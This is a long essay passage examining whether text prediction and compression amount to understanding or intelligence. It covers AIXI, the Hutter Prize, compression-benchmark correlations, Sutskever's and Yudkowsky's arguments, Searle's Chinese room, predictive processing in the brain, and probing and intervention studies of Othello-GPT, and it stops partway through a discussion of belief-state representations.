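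Suppose the agent can press either of two buttons, has ten presses left, and only two programs fit its experience. In both programs, the left button gives a reward of 0.3 per press. The right button gives nothing in the first program, which is 10 bits long, and 1 per press in the second, which is 12 bits long. The weights are 4 to 1, so the first program has a probability of 80 per cent.

For a single press, the left button is better because it earns 0.3, while the right button has an expected reward of 0.2. Over ten presses, always pressing left earns 3. Pressing right once and then pressing whichever button proved better earns an expected 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.7 = 4.16. AIXI therefore presses right first, mainly to find out which program is true.

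Solomonoff's predictor alone would supply only the 80 per cent. It has no reward to maximise and no rule for comparing plans, so nothing in it makes the information worth acquiring. In Hutter's theory, then, perfect prediction is only one component of an ideally intelligent agent, though arguably the more impressive one, since the rest is a vast but mechanical calculation. AIXI is uncomputable. Hutter's restricted version, which considers only programs up to a length l and a running time t, needs time on the order of t × 2^l, which doubles with every extra bit of allowed program length.

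### The Hutter Prize

In 2006 Hutter launched a prize for compressing an excerpt from English Wikipedia. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* argues that compressing data means finding regularities, which is hard, and that because Wikipedia is a snapshot of human knowledge, its ultimate compressor would have to "understand" all of that knowledge. Since 2020 the excerpt has been 1 billion bytes long. An entry's size includes both the compressed file and the program that unpacks it, and each 1 per cent cut in the record earns 5,000 euros.

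Vladimir Ivanov holds the current record with an entry of July 2026 that takes 100,424,672 bytes, a tenth of the original. He cut the previous record by 7.5 per cent, about as much as all the other winners since 2019 combined. That is 0.80 bits per character, which is below Shannon's estimate for English. The Wikipedia file is full of markup and other repetitive material that Shannon's passages lacked, so the lower figure does not mean that the program predicts English better than people do.

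The winning programs hardly seem like steps towards understanding. The previous record holder, David Freelan's *cmix-obias*, belongs to a family of programs that combine the predictions of many simple models. It also uses small neural networks, one with only 23,002 bytes of weights. The Hutter Prize rules let contestants tune a program to this one file, and the program may fail on every other input. Such a program would score close to zero on Legg and Hutter's measure.

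Zip software, which works largely by finding repeated strings, shrinks the Wikipedia file by 70 per cent, to about 300 million bytes. Nobody calls this method intelligent, yet Ivanov's entry removes only a further 20 per cent of the original file. The organisers can fairly reply that zip is nowhere near the ultimate compressor, but a smaller file shows only that a program has found more regularities, which may still be shallow.

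The prize also excludes the systems that people do call intelligent. Its rules allow roughly one processor core, 10 gigabytes of memory and 50 hours, and *The Hutter Prize* (Fraser, 2026) adds that contestants may not use graphics processors, the chips on which language models usually run. The essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* praises the rule that counts the size of the program, because it means contestants gain nothing by hiding the text inside the decompressor. But the essay calculates that a model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte must compress 800 terabytes of text to offset its extra size. By this standard, it concludes, a model like GPT-5 is "stupider than a cat". The essay proposes asking models to predict future edits to Wikipedia instead, because they cannot have memorized them.

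Neural networks do better when the limits are looser. The *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same file without the prize's limits on time and memory. In a May 2026 copy, a transformer called nncp is in first place with 107,261,318 bytes. Its decompressor takes up only about 630,000 bytes because the network starts untrained and learns from the text as it unpacks it, and Ivanov's entry is even smaller.

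### Tests on language models

Delétang and colleagues tested compression with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. According to *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024), Chinchilla can shrink the prize's Wikipedia file about twelvefold by compressing it in pieces of 2,048 bytes. That beats Ivanov's tenfold compression, but only if the size of the weights isn't counted. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the file.

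Wikipedia was probably also in Chinchilla's training text, so the results on images and sound are more telling. Delétang and colleagues gave the model small image patches and pieces of recorded speech as strings of bytes. It compressed the images to 43.4 per cent of their original size and the speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, a format designed for images, managed 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, a format designed for sound, 30.3 per cent. (These figures leave out the weights too.)

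A model trained on text can evidently use the bytes it has just read to pick up regularities in data very unlike text. That counts against a version of the restricted-domain view that limits this ability to language. It is weaker evidence that the model understands images, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and a program can use that to save many bits without recognizing a face or a tree, as PNG compression does.

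*Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* also suggests that any intelligence involved is in the predictor rather than the compressed file. In one experiment, a model trained on text that another model had compressed by arithmetic coding predicted no better than chance. Well-compressed text looks like random digits to anyone without the predictor, because the file holds only the information that the predictor's knowledge could not supply.

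Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, asked whether models that compress better also do better on tests. They tested 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks covering three areas: knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. For each area they collected about 100 million characters of related text, using web pages, Python code and mathematics papers respectively. They used recent text to limit the effect of memorization, instead of counting the size of the model as the Hutter Prize does. They measured compression in bits per character because models split text into tokens differently, which makes per-token results incomparable.

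The correlation between bits per character and the average score was about −0.95 in each area and −0.93 overall. A correlation of −1 would put all the models on a straight line, with scores rising as bits per character fell. A model's average score was typically within about 3 percentage points of the score predicted by a fitted line, which is close to the variation that rewording the prompts can cause. The models came from different companies and some had unusual designs, so the pattern is not limited to one family of models.

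Huang and colleagues overstate this correlation by calling it a "universal principle". They tested only language models trained on large collections of text, and developers with more computing power and good data tend to produce models that are better at both compression and tests. Similarly, height can correlate very strongly with vocabulary in a primary school because older children are taller and know more words, but that doesn't make height and vocabulary the same thing.

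Huang and colleagues left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the fit for mathematics because those models had apparently been trained on some of the test material. Their scores were generally higher than their compression predicted. DeepSeek's programming models also scored consistently above the line, perhaps for a similar reason. A developer can evidently raise scores without a matching gain in compression.

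More important for the restricted-domain view, the correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the test. Compression of program code predicted general knowledge less well, as did compression of ordinary web pages for mathematics. If low loss measured one general ability, the choice of text should matter less. This counts against Pachocki's proposal to use the loss on OpenAI's code as a benchmark for general intelligence, although his models differ from the ones tested and are much more capable.

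All 31 were base models, because post-trained models are no longer general predictors of text. Huang and colleagues cite earlier evidence, limited to Meta's Llama models, that a base model's loss still predicts its mathematical ability after further training. But performance can improve without better compression. Pachocki grants that a model does far better after writing out its reasoning, though its loss is the same.

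Some of the best evidence for compression comes from a much smaller system. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, won third place in the paper awards of the 2025 ARC Prize, a competition based on Chollet's puzzles. It trains a neural network on a single puzzle, with no other data, and looks for the shortest description of that puzzle. It solved about 20 to 34 per cent of the puzzles in the first ARC-AGI set and about 4 per cent in the harder second set. These scores are modest, and the two papers ranked above it reported better results on the first set using other methods. But the system started with almost no experience, as Chollet's definition requires, so the search for a short description did produce some new skill.

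### Which bits matter

Most of the bits in a text have little to do with what we would call thinking. Suppose a model's loss on a 1,000-token financial report averages 3 bits per token, or 3,000 bits in all, and the last token is the total of a column of figures. A model that can't add might give the right total a probability of 1/1,024, for a loss of 10 bits, while one that can add would lose almost nothing. Learning to add would therefore lower the loss on this report by about a third of one per cent. Another model could save the same 10 bits by predicting commas and line breaks slightly better, an average saving of 0.01 bits per token across the report, and its average loss would be the same as that of the model that learned to add.

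Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, suggest a way around this by requiring the receiver to reconstruct only something equivalent for the purpose at hand, much as JPEG drops detail that people can't see. For a story, that could mean the same events in different words. The sender tries numbered random seeds until it finds one that would make the receiving system produce an acceptable version, then transmits that seed's number, which takes 10 bits if there are 1,024 seeds.

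They also measure complete systems, in which a language model can look things up or use tools. In five small experiments, on tasks including chess moves, protein sequences and question answering, these additions shortened the code. This captures some of the ability that a model's own loss leaves out. But someone first has to decide which differences between two stories or two proteins count. The Hutter Prize's organisers chose file size because, unlike intelligence, it is a hard number, and a measure that depends on a judgement about what matters loses part of that advantage.

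## The argument that predicting text well requires understanding

Arguments that predictors are intelligent often rest on a few tokens that seem impossible to predict without understanding the text, such as the total in a financial report. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, gave the best-known example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, went further and argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it.

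### The detective novel

Sutskever's example is a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces who committed the crime, and the model has to predict the name. Sutskever gave this example to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, in March 2023, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4 (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*, 2023). In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he concludes that the better a network predicts the next word, the more it understands the text. He calls text "a projection of the world" and thinks a network that compresses text well must learn something about the process that produced it.

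Sutskever made the same argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year, saying that good prediction means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". What people write comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and he thinks a good enough predictor could deduce all of these from the text.

He is more cautious in an earlier version, in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), where he says that a very good model might only narrow the culprit down to two or three people. He also calls understanding "a bit of a nebulous concept" and likes next-word prediction partly because anyone can measure it.

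### Yudkowsky's harder cases

Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* replies to people who expect a model trained on human writing to be at most as intelligent as the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor 8,633 to predict the next number. With very large primes, that would mean reversing what is likely a one-way function.

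Yudkowsky also gives less artificial examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and a news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. People also make mistakes, and a model gets a lower loss if it can predict which mistake a particular person will make. He compares such a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce their errors on stage without being as prone to error herself.

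*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives an example closer to Sutskever's. A student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before answering. To predict an answer that nobody has given before, a model would have to work out what the professor knows and how it applies to the question. The page concludes that a model able to predict such answers could reason about new physics at least as well as the professor.

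These examples show that the log loss keeps rewarding improvement past the level of the people who wrote the text. Yudkowsky also calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the task is harder than being an actual human. Some commenters objected that people also face tasks with no upper limit, such as chess. He later accepted the milder reading that human-level ability isn't enough to predict everything in the training text.

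### The four premises

Sutskever's argument has four premises:

1. What people write depends on the world and on what the writers are thinking.
2. A model can reach the lowest possible loss only by modelling these causes.
3. Actual training gets close enough to the lowest loss for models to need to do this.
4. A system that models the causes of a text understands it.

If all four are true, today's models understand at least some of what they read.

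### How much a text reveals about its causes

The premise that writing depends on the world is hard to dispute. A football report depends on the match, and a love letter depends on the writer's feelings, or at least on what the writer wants the reader to believe about them. But many causes can produce the same words, and then nobody can identify the cause from the words alone.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, analyse this problem for the meaning that a speaker intends. They borrow an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" and means that his workmates should bring him one. They split the uncertainty about his meaning into two parts:

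H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

M is the intended meaning, U is the utterance and C is the context. The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning for someone who has only the words. On the right, H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the context, and I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that the context removes.

Suppose "Slab!" has four equally likely meanings, or 2 bits of uncertainty. If seeing the building site removes 1.9 bits, the workmates have 0.1 bits left. A model that reads only the word still has all 2 bits, so its best guess will be right a quarter of the time. Cheng and Cotterell prove limits of this kind for any system that works from the utterance alone, even a perfect learner with unlimited text.

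Their result is less damaging to Sutskever's argument than it may seem. The context includes any earlier conversation, which a language model can often read, so the model lacks only the part that nobody wrote down. A person who found only the word "Slab!" on a scrap of paper would be just as uncertain about what the builder wanted, and we wouldn't conclude that this person doesn't understand English. Critics who think that text can't teach meaning at all need a stronger argument, such as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's messages.

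### Shallow ways to a low loss

The log loss depends only on the probabilities a network assigns, not on how it computes them, so the loss itself does not require the network to model the causes of the text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* proves that optimizing next-token prediction can produce a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, that writes passages of any chosen length which tests of limited complexity cannot distinguish from the original text. This helps explain how training on one token at a time leads to coherent documents. But the proof also concerns only the network's output, and the network might produce such documents without modelling what they are about.

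Sutskever therefore needs to show that modelling the causes is the simplest way to get the right probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a good reason to think so. The fact that a chemical compound has a certain property, for example, explains statements in many contexts, as well as their paraphrases and translations. A model without that fact would need a separate regularity for each context. However, the paper assumes, without proving it, that models containing such facts usually prevail when there is enough data.

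This reasoning supports modelling only the causes that affect the words. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that information in the earlier text is irrelevant to the loss if it doesn't change the probabilities of the next token. If a character forges a will in chapter two and nobody refers to it again, ignoring the forgery doesn't increase a model's loss.

Even when a cause affects the words, a shallow regularity may predict them nearly as well. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) contrasts a "gullible detective", who may follow one prominent clue and ignore the rest, with a "brilliant detective", who makes the best possible use of all of them. A model could do better than the gullible detective without reasoning like the brilliant one, by learning that the most obvious suspect is usually innocent and that the culprit is often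 a helpful minor character. If these patterns narrow eight equally likely suspects to two, the loss on the culprit's name falls from 3 bits to 1. Checking everybody's alibi would then reduce the loss by only 1 more bit.

In *WHODUNIT*, Gupta (2025) tested Sutskever's example on mystery stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books. GPT-4-turbo named the right culprit 83.5 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 82.7 per cent and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 74.1 per cent. All three models are post-trained and well out of date, and Gupta acknowledges that their training data probably included the stories and discussions of them.

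To make memorization less useful, Gupta changed the characters' names. Accuracy dropped noticeably when he swapped all the names in a story, and it recovered somewhat when he used the names of film stars or Harry Potter characters instead. The models may have partly remembered the culprits' names. After a swap, a remembered name would belong to the wrong character, which would not happen if film stars' names replaced the originals. The recovery suggests that the models could also use the plot, though perhaps only to recognize a story they already knew. A better test would use base models and unpublished mysteries.

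Human scores at next-token prediction are further evidence that a low loss is possible without much understanding. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) reports that people who had practised for one or two hours still did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million weights. Yet people write more coherently than GPT-2. Predicting well requires giving a probability to every plausible continuation, rather than finding one sensible one as a writer does, and those probabilities depend partly on details of wording that don't affect whether the text makes sense.

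Williamson concludes from his geometry example that a system that is very good at next-token prediction must have some sort of understanding. This is plausible if "very good" includes predicting the names of points in unfamiliar proofs. But GPT-2 already predicted the next token better than people on average, so a model can be very good by human standards long before it can follow a proof.

### The culprit's share of the loss

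Suppose a detective novel has 100,000 tokens and a model's average loss on it is 3 bits per token, for a total of 300,000 bits. If there are eight equally likely suspects, a model that can't solve the mystery gives the culprit's name a probability of 1/8 and has a loss of 3 bits on it (counting the name as one token). A model that solves the mystery with certainty avoids that loss, which is 0.001 per cent of the total. Lowering the loss on every token by 0.00003 bits would reduce the total by the same amount.

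This percentage stays the same with more training text. If all 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1 405B's training text were detective novels, there would be 150 million novels, and solving every mystery would reduce the total loss by 450 million bits, which is still 0.001 per cent.

A better reply is that the abilities needed to solve the mystery also help predict other text. To solve it, a model has to keep track of where the characters were, what they knew and what they wanted. This also helps it predict what characters say throughout the novel, and what comes next in court reports, histories and emails. If these abilities saved 3 bits in every thousand tokens, they would lower the total loss by 0.1 per cent, a hundred times as much as predicting the culprits' names alone.

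Training also favours abilities with many uses. After the model reads "the murderer is Windibank", training adjusts its weights to make that name more likely in similar text. Much of this change may be memorization of one book, but some of it may also help the model predict other novels. When many texts push the weights in the same direction, their small effects add up to a general ability.

The reply is weaker for abilities that are useful in only a few places, and some tasks may need more computation than the network has. Yudkowsky notes that people may spend hours or days on a text, or an hour on a rap battle, while a network trained with log loss has to predict each token in a fixed number of steps, one for each of its layers.

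Yudkowsky's list of primes is the clearest example of an objective that rewards an ability without producing it. A model could predict the list better if it could factor very large numbers, but no amount of training will teach it to do so if there is no practical way to do it. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objects for this reason that we can learn little from the minimum of a loss function about how close a particular system can get to it.

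Whether training gets close enough depends on the ability. A model with a low average loss has probably learned the common and useful abilities. To find out whether it has learned a rarer one, researchers have to test it on new problems or look for the relevant computation inside it.

### The Chinese room

Even if a model represents the causes of a text, someone can deny that this is understanding. Lord Kelvin's tide-predicting machine, designed in the 1870s, used wheels and pulleys to add up the effects of the Moon and the Sun on the sea. It modelled the causes of the tides and predicted them well, but few people would say it understood them.

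The usual reply is that the machine could do only one thing with its model, while a person who understands tides can explain them, answer new questions about them and decide when to leave the harbour. Many language models can do some of this with what they read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone who praises a colleague only for always being on time, from which models can correctly infer that the speaker may not think highly of the colleague. The book still describes the field as deeply divided over whether a model that draws such inferences understands what it reads.

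The philosopher John Searle published the classic argument against machine understanding in 1980. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a closed room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back based on the shapes of the ones he received. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but Searle says he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

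According to the systems reply to Searle, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the paper he writes on. The whole system might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as a person understands English even though nobody expects a single neuron to.

Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The man would then contain the whole system but still have no idea what the Chinese symbols meant. He would know that the English word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but he would know only that certain Chinese symbols follow certain others.

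Defenders of the systems reply can say that the man would then have two separate sets of abilities, and that one could include an understanding of Chinese that he can't access through the other. If someone asked him in Chinese for the nearest hospital, he could use the memorized rules to give correct directions without being able to say in English what the question had been. This sounds strange, but so does memorizing enough rules to hold any conversation in Chinese, and our intuitions about such a case may be unreliable. Searle's answer assumes that the man would notice any understanding in his head, which his opponents deny.

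Searle's Chinese room argument applies to all programs, not just those that predict text. If he is right, no program understands merely by running, whether developers trained it on text, trained it by reward or copied it from a human brain. People who accept his conclusion should reject Sutskever's fourth premise, but they can't use the Chinese room to show that some other program understands better.

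The fourth premise is most defensible if understanding a text means being able to draw the right conclusions from it, notice when it is inconsistent and apply it to new cases. On this view, a model that represents the causes of a text and can use that representation to do all these things understands the text, to a greater or lesser degree. If understanding also requires a conscious experience of grasping the meaning, measuring the model's loss cannot settle whether it understands.

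### Whether a predictor can exceed the people it learns from

When Patel suggested that next-token prediction might match human performance but not surpass it, Sutskever disagreed. He said one could ask a sufficiently capable model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. Even if no such person exists, the model might be able to extrapolate from what it has learned about ordinary people. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

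Yudkowsky's examples offer a separate reason. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* also argues that a model isn't limited to the intelligence of the smartest authors, because predicting what comes next can be much harder than writing it. In a medical record, for instance, the doctor may describe a patient's symptoms and then copy down a laboratory test result. A model that reliably predicted the result from the symptoms would be better at diagnosis than the doctor, who only has to read it.

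A model can also do better than typical writers in a much simpler way. Suppose pupils work out 17 × 24, and 60 per cent of them get 408 while the rest make different mistakes. An ideal model gives 408 a probability of 0.6. If it always chooses the most likely answer, it will be right on every question of this kind, while the average pupil is right on only 60 per cent of them. This requires no extraordinary insight, but it fails when most people make the same mistake, because the most likely answer is then wrong.

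Sutskever's proposal has a serious problem. The training text contains few records of people wiser than everyone else, but many attempts by ordinary authors to write wise characters. If a prompt introduces the wisest person who ever lived, a good predictor may continue as one of those authors would. To produce real wisdom, the model would have to extrapolate beyond its data, and the log loss does not directly favor doing so.

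A predictor may also have an ability that it doesn't display. If a pupil usually makes mistakes, the predictor should predict a mistake, even if it could work out the correct answer. Similarly, the most probable next guess in the coin game could be a losing one.

So a base model could exceed the people it learned from in some respects, most clearly when the next words record a real-world result, as in the laboratory test. It is hard to establish how far it could exceed them, because the leading systems are all post-trained. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post called the question "academic" for this reason. The question has less practical importance than it did, but it still matters for deciding how much intelligence comes from prediction itself.

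### People as predictors

Sutskever also argues from a comparison with the brain. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he suggests that artificial neurons may not be very different from biological ones, so a large network that guesses the next word well may not be very different from a person speaking. The theory of predictive processing in neuroscience develops this comparison in more detail.

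According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals its senses are about to send. It compares each prediction with the signal that arrives, and uses the difference, the prediction error, to correct its picture of the world. Suppose you pick up a cup you expect to weigh 300 grams, and it feels like 500. The error is 200 grams. Because your senses are imprecise, your brain doesn't rely on them completely. If it relies equally on the expectation and the sensation, it will settle on 400 grams. Repeated errors also change the connections between neurons, which improves later predictions.

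This resembles the training of a language model. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that people are predictors at the same level of description as language models, and that neither are at the other levels:

| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the learner | Evolution, through survival and reproduction | Companies, in pursuit of profit |
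| How it learns | By predicting the next sensation | By predicting the next token |
| What it learns | A model of the world, used in ordinary thinking | Probably also a model of the world |
| How the parts do it | Ring-shaped patterns of activity in cells that track location | Helices that represent positions in a line of text |

For example, a child might learn to add partly because addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Alexander admits this is an oversimplification. In ordinary thinking, someone who meets a tiger predicts its next movement from what they know about tigers.

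Alexander concludes that people who say "humans are doing REAL THOUGHT" while AIs only predict tokens have confused these levels. He is right that training a system to predict doesn't rule out thought. But the comparison can't show that language models think, because similar objectives can produce very different systems. The claim in the table that a language model has learned a model of the world is marked "probably", and evidence for it has to come from experiments on the networks.

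### Evidence for prediction in the brain

Some of the evidence comes from vision. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short line but weakly to one that continues past the small area the cell covers. This is odd if the cells just detect lines. In *Predictive coding in the visual cortex* (1999), Rao and Ballard suggested that the cells signal prediction errors. Lines in natural scenes usually continue, so the part of a long line inside the small area can be predicted from the part outside it, which leaves little error. When Rao and Ballard trained a computer model on natural images to predict its input in this way, its error-signalling units behaved like the cells. This evidence isn't decisive, because inhibition from neighbouring cells could also explain the weak response.

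Studies of reading bear more directly on the comparison with language models. DeLong, Urbach and Kutas (2005) had people read sentences such as "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", followed by either "a kite" or "an airplane". Electrical activity at the scalp differed between "a" and "an", before the noun appeared, which suggested that readers were expecting a word that takes "a". Nieuwland and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 people. They confirmed the response to unexpected nouns but found no reliable effect at "a" or "an". People probably anticipate what is coming, but it is less clear that they routinely predict the exact word.

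Goldstein and colleagues (2022) recorded directly from the brains of nine epilepsy patients who were listening to a podcast. The activity before a word began carried information about which word it would be, and surprising words produced a stronger response afterwards. Goldstein and colleagues took this as a sign that brains, like language models, predict the next word. But neighbouring words in speech are related, so activity that reflects only the previous words will also carry some information about the next one. Antonello and Huth argue that language models match brain recordings well because the models learn features useful for many language tasks, which a brain could also learn without predicting the next word.

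### Where the comparison with brains fails

The evidence is consistent with the brain making many predictions, but Alexander's comparison holds only if prediction is the brain's main way of learning. He calls it the most powerful way and says neuroscientists increasingly see it as a key organizing principle. That view is still disputed, and people clearly have other sources of guidance, such as hunger, pain and emotion.

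In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 conversation with Patel, Sutskever describes a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever uses the case to suggest that emotions help people judge how well things are going before they see the final result. He thinks a model might acquire something similar from predicting text, but he isn't sure. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, makes the related objection that people also generate and evaluate what they say, and that prediction doesn't explain why they want to say it.

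Another difference is that people can check their predictions against the world. If you expect a stair that isn't there, you find out when your foot hits the floor. A base model that predicts the wrong token learns only what somebody wrote, so if the writer was mistaken about the stair, the model will learn the mistake. People can also move to get a better view or test a guess, which some versions of predictive processing treat as part of the same predictive process. People keep learning throughout their lives, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends.

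People and models may differ most in what they learn from a given amount of experience. Sutskever told Patel that there is probably no human equivalent of training on a huge collection of text. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less than a model, but knows it "much more deeply" and doesn't make the same mistakes. In his view, models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He later clarified that larger models would keep improving but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

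Evolution might account for some of this difference, because it prepared people to see and move. But Sutskever doubts that it can explain why people also learn mathematics and programming so efficiently, since their distant ancestors did neither. He suspects that people have a better method of learning. If so, language models may gain real understanding by predicting text but need far more examples than people do.

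## Whether predictors build internal models of what the text describes

Sutskever's argument works only if trained networks model the causes of what they read, and Alexander assumes that they probably do when he compares them with the brain. Researchers can't tell from the loss whether a network does this, so they have looked inside networks, mostly small ones that they trained from scratch on board games, street directions or simulated data. These small networks differ greatly from large language models, but their "worlds" are simple enough that researchers know the right answer at every step.

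### Two senses of "world model"

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some part of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. This definition covers both state representations and transition models. A state representation records how things are now, such as which pieces are on which squares of a chessboard. A transition model describes how the state changes, which Zhu writes as the probability of the next state given the current state and an action. On a map of Manhattan, a pin marking someone's location represents the state, and the streets supply the transition model needed to work out where that person would be after walking two blocks north.

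Researchers can look for a state representation or a transition model in a network by reading its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They can also change the activations and see whether the output changes to match, or test the network on situations unlike its training data. Reading and changing activations mostly give evidence about state representations. A transition model is easier to detect in unfamiliar situations, where the network has to track the consequences of events in an order that its training data didn't contain.

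### How a probe works and why it proves little

A probe is a small program that predicts the state from the activations. To train one, researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know the true state and record the activations. The simplest type, a linear probe, computes a score for each possible answer by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest score. For one square of a board, the possible answers might be black, white and empty. After training, the researchers test the probe on new inputs.

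A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but a network can contain information it doesn't use. The wear on a car's tyres reveals roughly how far the car has travelled, yet the car doesn't use that wear to measure distance. A probe with many weights may also compute the information itself. If the activations only preserve the list of moves in a game, such a probe could learn to work out the board from the list. Researchers partly control for this by training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, which also preserves some of its input.

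Intervention gives stronger evidence than probing alone. Researchers change the activations partway through the computation so that the probe reads a different state, then let the network finish. If its predictions now fit the altered state, the network uses that information.

### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer from scratch to predict moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A new disc flips any straight line of the opponent's discs that it traps against another of the player's own discs, and every legal move must flip at least one disc. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares on which a player can move. It was not given the rules or the layout of the board, such as the fact that C4 is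 next to C5.

One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the move that the first version rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. The figure was 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a version on 20 million games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and thus a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so it can't have memorized whole games. (It could have met some of the same boards by other routes.)

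Li and colleagues then tested whether probes could recover the state of the board from the network's activations. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent. A nonlinear probe got only 1.7 per cent of squares wrong in the version trained on random games, compared with about 25 per cent in the untrained network.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Because the players alternate, a black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent. A probe may therefore fail only because the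 researchers chose the wrong description of the state.

The interventions provide the best evidence. Li and colleagues altered the network's representation of one square in each of 1,000 positions and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Its predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the intervention. On 1,000 boards that can't occur in legal play, the average was 0.06. No training game contains these boards, so the network can't have been looking up memorized positions. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations. When they erased a disc instead, the average was 0.02 errors.

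Othello-GPT therefore represents the state of the board and uses that representation, although not for everything. Nanda and colleagues found that near the end of a game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computes the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves by then, so a simpler method may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, which suggests that the network combines a world model with shortcuts.

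How it gets from the list of moves to the board is less clear. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, eight in this case, so it can't update the board one move at a time through a 60-move game. Nanda and colleagues found that it does represent which discs each move flips, which they took as a hint about a computation they hadn't fully traced. (The theorem that general agents must contain world models doesn't help here, because Othello-GPT pursues no goals.)

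*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the experiment to several other language models and concludes that they also learn the layout of the board. In 2024, Adam Karvonen trained a network on chess transcripts and found that it represented the players' skill as well as the board. When he added a vector for high skill to its activations, it won up to 2.6 times as often. This fits Sutskever's claim that a predictor models the people behind the text, and it clearly shows that a predictor can have an ability it doesn't normally display.

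### Representing uncertainty about the state

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly, but a text often leaves the situation it describes uncertain. An ideal predictor would then assign a probability to each possible state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether small transformers trained from scratch do this. Their training data came from hidden Markov processes, which move randomly between hidden states and emit a token at each step.

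One of their examples prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. An observer sees the digits but doesn't know where in the cycle they began. The observer's probabilities for what comes next are:

| Digits seen | Fixed 0 | Fixed 1 | Random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
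| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The three probabilities in the middle of each row make up a belief state. After 10 and after 01, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a network that only had to predict that digit could treat the two cases alike. But if the next digit is 0, the one after it has to be 1 in the first case (100) and 0 in the second (010). A network that ignored the difference would predict that later digit less accurately.

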